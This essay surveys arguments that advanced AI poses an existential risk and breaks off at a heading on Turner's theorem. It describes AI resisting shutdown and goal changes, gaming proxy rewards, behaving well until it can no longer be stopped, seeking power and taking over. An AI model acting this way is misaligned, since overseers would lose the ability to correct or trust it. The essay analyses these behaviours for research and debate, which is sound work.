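# Three arguments that advanced AI poses an existential risk: first principles, natural selection and concrete scenarios

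## What the three arguments try to show

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the hypothesised danger that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected intelligent machines eventually to take control. Academics wrote little about the risk until the 2010s, when rapid progress in machine learning made it seem less remote.

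People take the existential risk from advanced AI seriously for different reasons. Some reason from general premises about intelligence and goals. Others expect competition among AI systems to favour harmful ones, much as natural selection favours whatever spreads. A third group describes specific sequences of events that would end in catastrophe. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the other two, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

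### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The clearest example is an asteroid as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Nuclear war is a less clear example because, as Vold and Harris point out, experts give it a low probability of causing extinction, even though the world's arsenals could cause unprecedented deaths. The explosions would not reach everyone, so extinction would have to come later, when ruined land left survivors without enough essentials. Vold and Harris think AI is also more likely to cause extinction indirectly than by killing everyone outright.

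In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" almost interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. That would be tidier, but it would leave out disempowerment, which is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, with or without extinction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares disempowerment to the position of a child king whose more competent advisers run the country, in its wiki page *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. Under disempowerment, that arrangement would be permanent. It might not be a disaster, since competent regents sometimes govern well, and AI Impacts lists as a separate premise that a future outside human control would probably be bad for humans.

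Advanced AI is a loose term for systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. A system that could run a drug company's research, negotiate its contracts and write its software would qualify, while a chess program that beats every grandmaster is too narrow. The most extreme form is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

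An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person choosing each step. Software that translates a sentence on request is barely an agent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays a much clearer example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic says that an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and that the model started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and produced a system that boots on a laptop.

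A final goal is what an agent ultimately aims at, and an instrumental goal is one that matters only as a means. If someone buys a train ticket to see her sister, the visit is her final goal and buying the ticket is an instrumental one. For an AI system with the final goal of curing a disease, getting more computing power and staying switched on would be instrumental goals. Saying that a system has a goal means that its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome, even when circumstances change. It doesn't imply that the system has an inner life.

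An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Swoboda and colleagues use the standard illustration of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. Similarly, a clinic might tell its booking system to keep the calendar full and find that the system has filled the gaps with invented patients. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. Vold and Harris complain that films have misled the public about this by focusing on conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity.

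Deliberate human misuse is a separate source of risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. The system did what its users asked, so eliminating misalignment could leave this danger unchanged. It could even increase the danger, because an obedient system would also follow malicious users' instructions. The three arguments concern AI that is misaligned or that no one controls, and they would still apply if every user meant well.

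### Possible, likely, and by what mechanism

The sentence "AI poses an existential risk" can mean three different things. It can mean that catastrophe is possible, in the sense that nothing in physics, engineering or human affairs rules it out. It can mean that catastrophe is likely within some period. Or it can mean that a known mechanism would cause catastrophe, through steps that someone could trace from present conditions.

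Explaining how a disaster would happen is separate from showing that it is likely. Scientists understand fairly well how a giant asteroid would kill people, but they think such an impact is extremely unlikely in any one century. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing how any particular fire will start. The claim that a disaster is possible is the weakest of the three and justifies very little by itself, since many terrible things are possible.

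Writers on AI too often move from a claim about what is possible to a claim about what will happen. In Vold and Harris's reconstruction of the first-principles argument, it is *possible* to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence, and humans *may* not be able to control it, so it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. AI Impacts sets out a similar argument with stronger claims: humans *will* build AI agents and *won't* work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, so AI systems *will* control most of the future. Someone who defends the cautious version and then quotes the bold conclusion has skipped the hard part, which is to show that developers would build such systems and fail to align them.

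Claims about likelihood also need a date and a definite outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Either event could fall well short of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The same article reports that researchers who fear such outcomes generally think they are a few years away rather than a few months.

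### The three arguments in outline

The first-principles argument derives the risk from general premises about intelligence, goals and power. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom gave it its classic form, and Joseph Carlsmith later assigned a probability to each step. It relies mainly on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have decent aims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. From these claims and the difficulty of specifying what people really want, proponents conclude that a capable misaligned agent has reason to resist correction and to take what humans need. The cautious form of the argument is meant to show that this outcome is possible, and stronger forms that it is likely.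 The argument doesn't depend on which company builds the system or when, but because it is so general, it provides little information about the goals that any actual training method would produce.

The selection argument, which Dan Hendrycks has done most to develop, starts from a population of AI systems rather than a single powerful one. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, together known as the Lewontin conditions. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones out of old ones, and customers adopt some designs far more widely than others. An AI system's fitness is the rate at which people or other systems copy, deploy or imitate it. Its behaviour is selfish if it spreads the system's own design at the expense of others, whether or not this is intended. If selfish behaviour raises fitness, it will become more common even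 if every developer would prefer otherwise. The argument aims to show that competition makes an existential catastrophe likely, but it gives little indication of how fast the change would happen. An obvious objection is that humans do much of the selecting, as they do with dogs, which are mostly friendly.

The scenario argument describes specific sequences of events that would lead to catastrophe, as in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in narrative form. It is meant to show skeptics how software could kill people or seize a country. A single detailed story is almost certain to be wrong as a prediction, because every added detail lowers the probability that events will match it. A scenario can therefore be excellent evidence that a route to catastrophe exists but poor evidence of how likely that route is. To support a claim about likelihood, defenders of the argument have to describe many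 routes and estimate how much of the total risk they cover.

| Argument | What it takes as given | How it reasons | What it concludes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-principles | Intelligence does not guarantee good goals; most goals call for survival and resources; people cannot reliably set an AI system's goals | From general premises to a conclusion about capable agents | Misaligned AI could take control, or in stronger versions probably would | Training that reliably produces the intended goals, or capable systems that do not seek power |
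| Selection | AI systems vary, pass on their traits and compete | From the conditions for natural selection to the traits that spread | Selfish behaviour tends to spread and human influence to shrink | Firm human control over which systems spread, with safety among the selected traits |
| Scenario | Present conditions, plus plausible choices by companies, governments and AI systems | Step by step along one or more routes | At least one credible route leads to catastrophe | An impossible step, or a dependable chance to intervene, on every route |

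### Valid, sound and probable

An argument is valid when the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The distinction helps in assessing the "second species argument" on AI Impacts' list, which has two steps. The first is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior abilities to think and coordinate, so any new "species" with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. The second is that AI will in effect be such a species, so AI will dominate humans. The second step is valid because it applies a general rule to a case, but the first is invalid because one species' rise to power does not guarantee that the next will follow the same path. AI Impacts also records elephants as a counterexample to the rule itself, since they are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. If these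 objections succeed, they remove one reason to expect AI dominance, though the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

Hardly anyone is certain of every premise in an argument about future technology, so many writers treat the argument as a chain of premises that each carry a probability. The rule for three premises A, B and C is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

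80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* contains a short chain of reasoning. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thinks that AI systems would then probably take over. If "probably" means a chance of more than one half, his two judgements imply a chance of takeover above one in six.

Longer chains of premises are sensitive to small differences of opinion. Someone who gives each of five premises a 90% chance, given the ones before it, ends up with a 59% chance that all five are true. With 70% for each, the result is 17%. Each estimate has to take the earlier premises as given because the premises can be linked. For example, if reckless competition between companies and the failure of their safety checks each have an even chance, but always occur together, the chance of both is one half.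 Multiplying the separate figures would wrongly give a quarter.

If the premises together guarantee catastrophe, the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the overall risk, because catastrophe could also happen when some premise is false. The individual probabilities are personal judgements. Vold and Harris decline to give any because, they say, existential catastrophes have no precedent, so there are no past frequencies to base an estimate on.

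### What all three assume about capability

Every version of the case assumes that AI will come to exceed people at activities that confer power, such as research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and that it will have the means to act on the world. The versions differ in how much superiority they require. The first-principles argument usually requires a decisive strategic advantage, by which Vold and Harris mean capability well above the human level in the domains that matter. One way to get there is an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. In this process, now called recursive self-improvement, a machine that surpasses humans at designing machines builds a better designer, which then builds an even better one. The selection argument can work with less, since a system need only be useful enough for firms to prefer it to human staff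 and to keep running more copies. *AI 2027* depends on AI that speeds up AI research.

In late 2026, AI systems are improving very fast on work that a computer can mark, but they remain less dependable on other work. Staff from METR, an evaluation non-profit, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was progressing roughly twice as fast as a year before, and attributed most of the gain to help from AI. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

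The doubling is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence is mainly a series of test scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the speed-up at about 1.4 times after allowing for one model in the series that came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump.

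Such tests may also leave out important parts of real work. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks requiring judgement to METR's suite. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. If Naam is right, forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two look much too early. The three arguments would then be less urgent, but their logic would be unaffected, since none of them depends on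 a date. A lasting limit on AI capability, below the level at which systems could overpower or displace people, would be a far more serious problem for all three.

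## The first-principles argument, premise by premise

Superior capability would not by itself endanger anyone, because a machine that outperformed every scientist and every general might still do only what its owners wanted. The first-principles argument tries to show why it might not. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals looked harmless. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added that great intelligence does not bring good goals with it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the two ideas with an account of how one machine might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In its bold form, the argument has five premises:

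1. People will build AI agents that far outperform humans at the activities that confer power.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good final goals, so an extremely capable agent could aim at something terrible or pointless.
3. Developers will not reliably give these agents the goals they intend, so some agents will have other goals.
4. Almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to keep running, protect its goal and gain resources, including at people's expense.
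5. People will fail to stop agents that act on those reasons.

Conclusion: AI agents will permanently take control of the future from humanity.

Calling this an existential catastrophe also requires judging that such a future would be far worse than the one people could otherwise have had. The cautious version of the argument replaces "will" with "may" throughout.

### Machines that outperform people

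Part of the case for expecting such machines is physical. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second. The skull limits the size of a brain, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes these comparisons from Bostrom's book and concludes that human thinking is nowhere near a hard limit. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how soon anyone will find programs that use the hardware well.

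In his book, Bostrom expects AI systems to find many of those programs themselves, in an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. The chip industry, for example, needs about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of its chips as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks, because if every step of research but one speeds up, the remaining step still limits the pace of the whole process. And he points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

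A simple equation helps to locate the disagreement. Let I be the capability of the AI systems that do AI research, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^p,

where c is a constant and p measures how strongly better systems speed up further improvement. If p is greater than 1, each doubling of capability comes faster than the one before, and growth explodes until something outside the equation stops it. If p equals 1, doublings arrive at regular intervals. If p is less than 1, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer. Thorstad's reasons all push p down. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly thanks to help from AI, shows that the feedback exists, but a single doubling of speed is compatible with any of the three cases.

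A slow or modest feedback loop would greatly weaken the version of the argument in which one machine far outpaces everyone else, but other versions would survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes "supernumerosity", in which millions of AI systems with roughly human ability could run much of the economy and many weapons without any of them being a superintelligence. Carlsmith also relies less than earlier writers on rapid escalation. If Thorstad's objection is right, it mainly means there is more time before the danger arrives.

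### Intelligence and final goals

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He imagines a brilliant machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

The main support for the thesis is that planning works the same way whatever the goal. Route-finding software can guide an ambulance or a getaway car, and better software gets either there sooner. Carlsmith borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a program is designed to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to conclude that it should try to win instead.

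Someone who believes in objective moral truths might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them and act on them. If the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, a machine could know these truths and not act on them. This would support Bostrom's position, but he doesn't rely on it. He argues that even if moral truths motivate whoever fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on a Wednesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

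In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that this defence exposes a flaw in the argument, which uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a machine could surpass humans across the board and escape their control requires general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. The premise that the machine could have a monstrous or silly goal requires a narrower, instrumental intelligence. The two premises may therefore not be true of the same machine, because a generally intelligent machine might decide to give up counting sand, and a merely instrumental one might never escape human control.

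The best reply uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense throughout. Research, hacking, persuasion and military planning are the abilities that would let a machine overpower people, and all of them are instrumental. A machine that could also reflect on its goals would have to judge them by some standard, and its existing standard may endorse them. It could understand ethics without acting on it, as a skilled con artist can. Müller and Cannon would be right if broad competence at planning required a disposition to adopt decent goals. They don't show this, and intelligent people who commit atrocities suggest otherwise.

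The orthogonality thesis is weaker than many people think, however. Bostrom says only that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in principle, and Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be benevolent, but gives no reason to expect it to be malevolent or indifferent. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about how developers give systems their goals.

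### What training puts into a system

Modern AI systems get their goals from training rather than from code written line by line. Developers set up a process that scores a system's behaviour and adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the score. Carlsmith describes two ways this can produce the wrong goals.

One problem is that developers train systems on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. In one experiment, a system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, a system that learned a grasping task from human feedback moved its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it were holding the object. Developers can usually correct such errors in weak systems, but correction gets harder as systems find solutions that people neither foresee nor fully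 understand. Much of AI's usefulness comes from finding such solutions.

The other problem would remain even if the score captured exactly what the developers wanted, because a system can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to seek green arrows instead of exits. Both goals earn a perfect score in training, and the difference shows only when someone moves the arrow. Carlsmith adds that improving the system's understanding of human wishes would not solve this problem, since a system can know exactly what people want without making it a goal.

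Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turn these possibilities into a confident prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a system's numbers but not what the resulting numbers do. In their view, training systems to do difficult work will make them pursue outcomes persistently, since persistence solves hard problems. The outcomes they pursue will depend on whatever happened to accompany success in training. A much more powerful system will have options that never came up in training, and it will use them to satisfy its odd preferences in ways unrelated to human welfare. They think a world of healthy, free people would be the best outcome for very few of the preferences it might have.

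Their main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced people who want sweet food, sex, status and companionship rather than people who want to spread their genes. Those desires went with reproduction in the ancestral environment, but people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy the desires without serving reproduction. Carlsmith uses the same analogy more cautiously. He notes that early humans had no concept of a gene, so selection could hardly have given them the goal of spreading genes, whereas a system that starts out with sophisticated concepts might learn the intended goal more easily. He also describes simulated creatures that evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. They became so attached to trees that, once past breeding age, they starved rather than leave them.

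Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, had already objected to the analogy in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2023. He argued that evolution selects genomes, which specify a brain that learns and circuits that reward it for certain experiences, rather than an adult's desires. A child comes to want ice cream by eating some and enjoying it. Pope therefore considered learning within one lifetime a closer counterpart to AI training than evolution, and people do tend to value what their brains rewarded as they learned. Evolution could not prevent a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had none, whereas AI developers choose what their systems encounter and what to reward.

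Pope's correction considerably weakens the best-known precedent. It doesn't establish that training works, since people also come to want things their parents never meant to encourage, and the maze example doesn't involve genomes. Carlsmith calls it an open empirical question how often systems will learn the wrong goal, and one case, evolution, isn't enough to settle it.

Some of the sharpest reviews of the book came from people who share much of its concern. The philosopher William MacAskill found the evolution analogy weak because developers, unlike natural selection, are trying to produce particular goals. They can also test a system in a huge range of situations and examine its internal workings. He objected that the book treats every misaligned system as catastrophically misaligned. An AI system with slightly wrong goals might be cautious enough to prefer a modest, secure share of resources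 to a gamble on seizing everything. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book drops its authors' older case for an intelligence explosion but still assumes a sharp break between the systems people can study and the systems that could kill them. If progress is gradual, lessons from the weaker systems ought to carry over.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there will be a break however smooth the progress is, because people can learn from a system's failures only until it can overpower them, and after that a failure kills them. The methods must therefore work the first time they are used in conditions that no safe test can reproduce. Max Harms, a colleague at their institute, defended the book against Collier and denied that its argument needs an intelligence explosion. The same doubt applies to MacAskill's cautious system, because developers would have to instil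 its caution too. These replies explain why people could not recover from a late failure, but they don't show that methods which had worked on a long series of slightly weaker systems would suddenly fail. The near-certainty of the book's title depends on that claim.

### From a chess robot to a general rule

Suppose training does produce an unintended goal. Omohundro argued that the AI could be dangerous even if the goal sounds harmless, as most do. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he considers a robot that cares only about chess. He predicts that unless its designers are very careful, it will resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

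He begins with a theorem from economics. A utility function assigns a number U to each outcome according to how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o, given a) × U(o).

According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising such a quantity can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle without ending up better off. Omohundro expects a system that can rewrite itself to find and remove such weaknesses, and so come to pursue a clearly defined goal consistently.

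The other tendencies follow by arithmetic. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, but there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off before it plays any. Disabling the switch would take time in which it could have won 10 games. The robot can expect 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 wins if it leaves the switch alone and 990 if it disables it. It disables the switch because it can't win games while it is off, even though the calculation places no value on survival itself.

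Similar reasoning applies to changes to the goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, considers someone who tries to make the chess robot play checkers as well. The robot would judge the change by how many chess games it would win, and it would win fewer if it divided its time. The page also predicts that such a system would harden itself against damage, store its data in several places and guard against deception. More energy, matter and computing power would also help it play chess, as they would help with almost any other goal.

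Bostrom generalised the point beyond chess as the instrumental convergence thesis. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, yet most do, because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goal to make its promises credible, and software that can copy itself freely may not care what happens to any particular copy.

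The expected utility theorem supports the argument less than it seems to. It requires an agent's choices to be consistent but does not restrict what the agent may value. A robot that put a high value on letting people switch it off would be just as consistent as one that disabled the switch. The calculation also depends on circumstances. The robot would do better to leave the switch alone if disabling it took as long as 60 games, or if a failed attempt would probably lead its owners to scrap it. Omohundro himself defines the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

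*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises a more radical objection. It argues that a chess program searches through board positions and its goal has no meaning outside them, so more computing power could never lead it to guard its off switch. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but not of a system that plans with a model of the wider world that includes its own computer, power supply and owners. Carlsmith therefore restricts the thesis to systems with what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that they represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

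Humans are another apparent counterexample, since most of them do not devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replies that for most people, gaining power takes a lot of effort. Few will try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI system with abilities far beyond ours might find many easy ways to gain power. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Nobody rewarded the agents for handling the blocks and ramps there, but both teams learned to take control of them because doing so helped them win.

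That experiment shows only that the tendency can arise in a simple game where nobody tried to suppress it. Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical claim and thinks it could fail in several ways. Training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power, though he suspects this would be hard to arrange in a system that can see how useful power is. Developers could also favour short-term goals, since a system whose goals extend only an hour ahead has little use for a plan that takes a year to work, but companies will want AI for long-term work such as running factories and managing research projects. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since tried to prove versions of the thesis. The informal argument supports a claim about incentives, and whether a system acts on an incentive depends on everything else in its training and circumstances.

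### Whether people could stop it

If a single machine had a decisive advantage over everyone else, people would by definition have little chance of stopping it. Carlsmith doesn't assume such an advantage, so he has to consider how a contest for power might go. He warns against treating "better than human" as "able to do anything". A misaligned system might need computing power that other people own, chips from factories that cost billions of dollars, and experiments that take months. It would also face human institutions equipped with AI of their own. Serious accidents short of catastrophe could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

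He also sees ways these defences might fail. Capabilities might rise too quickly for anyone to learn from accidents. Safer systems might cost more or work less well, so that cautious companies lose ground to reckless ones. A misaligned system with long-term goals would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, so its record would reassure its developers. Humans could also lose control of their future to many competing AI systems without any one of them ruling the world, just as chimpanzees have no say in theirs even though no single human controls the planet.

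### Putting numbers on the premises

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, have strategic awareness, and surpass the best humans at some tasks that confer power.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
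| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower than expected |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of narrow tools may do the work instead |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
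| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Earlier, smaller failures may prompt corrections |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain it even after great damage |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | AI systems might create a good future |

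He rounds the result to about 5% and would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He considers all these figures unstable. Plausible low and high inputs gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

A reader who has watched AI improve since 2021 might now treat the first two premises as certain. With the other four figures in the table unchanged, the total would be 9.9%. Most of the remaining gap between this result and Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty comes from the premises about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain unsafe ones, each of which Carlsmith puts at 40%.

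### Does multiplying stages bias the result?

Yudkowsky argues that this style of estimate is prone to an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With even odds at each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

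The errors come from the numbers people multiply, not from the multiplication itself. A candidate who survives four stages has probably shown strengths that will help him through the fifth, but forecasters find it hard to imagine having learned this, so they set the later probabilities too low. They are also reluctant to call anything almost certain. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot get more than 53% from six premises or 35% from ten, even if every premise deserves 98%, which would give 89% for six. The outcome may also come about by a route that skips one of the stages.

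Carlsmith discusses all three problems. He accepts that his result is only a lower bound, since catastrophe could come by another route. To check for the other two problems, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a list of ways things could turn out well, to see whether the gloomy wording had influenced him. He points out that a shorter argument can also mislead, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen, and some outcomes do require many things to go right or wrong.

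This is a fair defence of the method, but the check is weak. Carlsmith already knew his answer when he rewrote the argument, and he tried to keep his figures consistent. Giving the long and short versions to different people and comparing the results would be more informative. Without such a test, the 5% is best taken as a summary of one careful person's doubts. The objection is a good reason to suspect that the figure is too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

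### Two premises and four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues shorten the argument much further, to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. Political rule by AI doesn't count on its own, so their definition is narrower than disempowerment. They then identify four main "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. In the first two, AI never becomes powerful enough, and in the others it does but humanity survives anyway.

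A technical plateau would occur if the science proved too hard. The obstacle would have to last for as long as people kept trying to overcome it, and Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. Doubts about present methods, such as whether there is enough human-written text to train on, seem more relevant to the next few decades.

A cultural plateau means that humanity bans the research. Governments would have to agree on the danger, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the most plausible triggers, provided that AI clearly caused it and that nobody could blame an easily fixed fault. They suggest that safety work that prevents medium-sized accidents may therefore also prevent a ban that would have averted a much larger accident. They recommend preparing to use any accident to win support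 for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does harm of its own and may change nothing.

In the alignment story, powerful AI systems do not have the goal of destroying us. Indifference to us would be enough, as with a machine whose only goal is to do pure mathematics. But even indifferent machines use energy and materials that people need, and people will try to control the machines. Companies would also have little use for an indifferent machine, so they would resume developing one that served them, possibly against their competitors.

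In the oversight story, some powerful systems do want to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues object that every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year, independent from year to year, gives a 95% chance of disaster over 3,000 years. This conclusion depends heavily on the risk staying roughly constant. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total would never reach 2%. Cappelen and colleagues expect surges of danger whenever a new capability outruns the existing safeguards. That is plausible for a period of rapid progress, but much harder to know for the next three millennia.

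The paper estimates the overall danger by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. An optimist who gives every story a 90% chance gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%, and even odds on each produce 6.25%. The paper mistakenly says that the optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does. That ratio applies to the chance of destruction, and their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three.

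Cappelen and colleagues say that their framing shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. The shift is smaller than it sounds, because sceptics don't have to pick one survival story, and moderate confidence in each of the four is enough to make survival very likely. Getting the risk low enough to ignore is much harder. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of success if it does, to keep the risk of destruction at or below 5%.

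## Formal results on whether agents seek power

Omohundro's chess robot has reason to disable its off switch, but it is one robot with one goal. Instrumental convergence is a claim about almost all goals, so proving it requires a way to reason about many goals at once. Researchers who attempt this model an agent's choices and their outcomes, define power within that model, and decide how to count the possible goals or what probability to assign each one. People rarely dispute the mathematics, but they disagree about whether counting goals tells us anything about the AI systems that people will build.

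### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to a single outcome, or keep running and choose among three others, such as settling in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. To represent our ignorance of its goal, we draw each outcome's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties almost impossible. The agent will bring about the outcome with the highest reward.

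Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 and staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on made k outcomes available instead of three, it would be best with probability k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

Counting the ways to arrange a fixed set of rewards gives the same answer without any probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Six of them give shutdown the highest reward, and the other 18 give it to the kitchen, the garden or the garage.

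In this model, staying on has a three-to-one advantage only because the agent can choose where to go next. Suppose chance instead sent it to one of the three places, each with the same probability. The agent would then compare the reward for shutdown with the average reward of the three places. If the rewards were drawn from a symmetric distribution, like a bell curve, it would prefer shutdown half the time.

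### Turner's theorem

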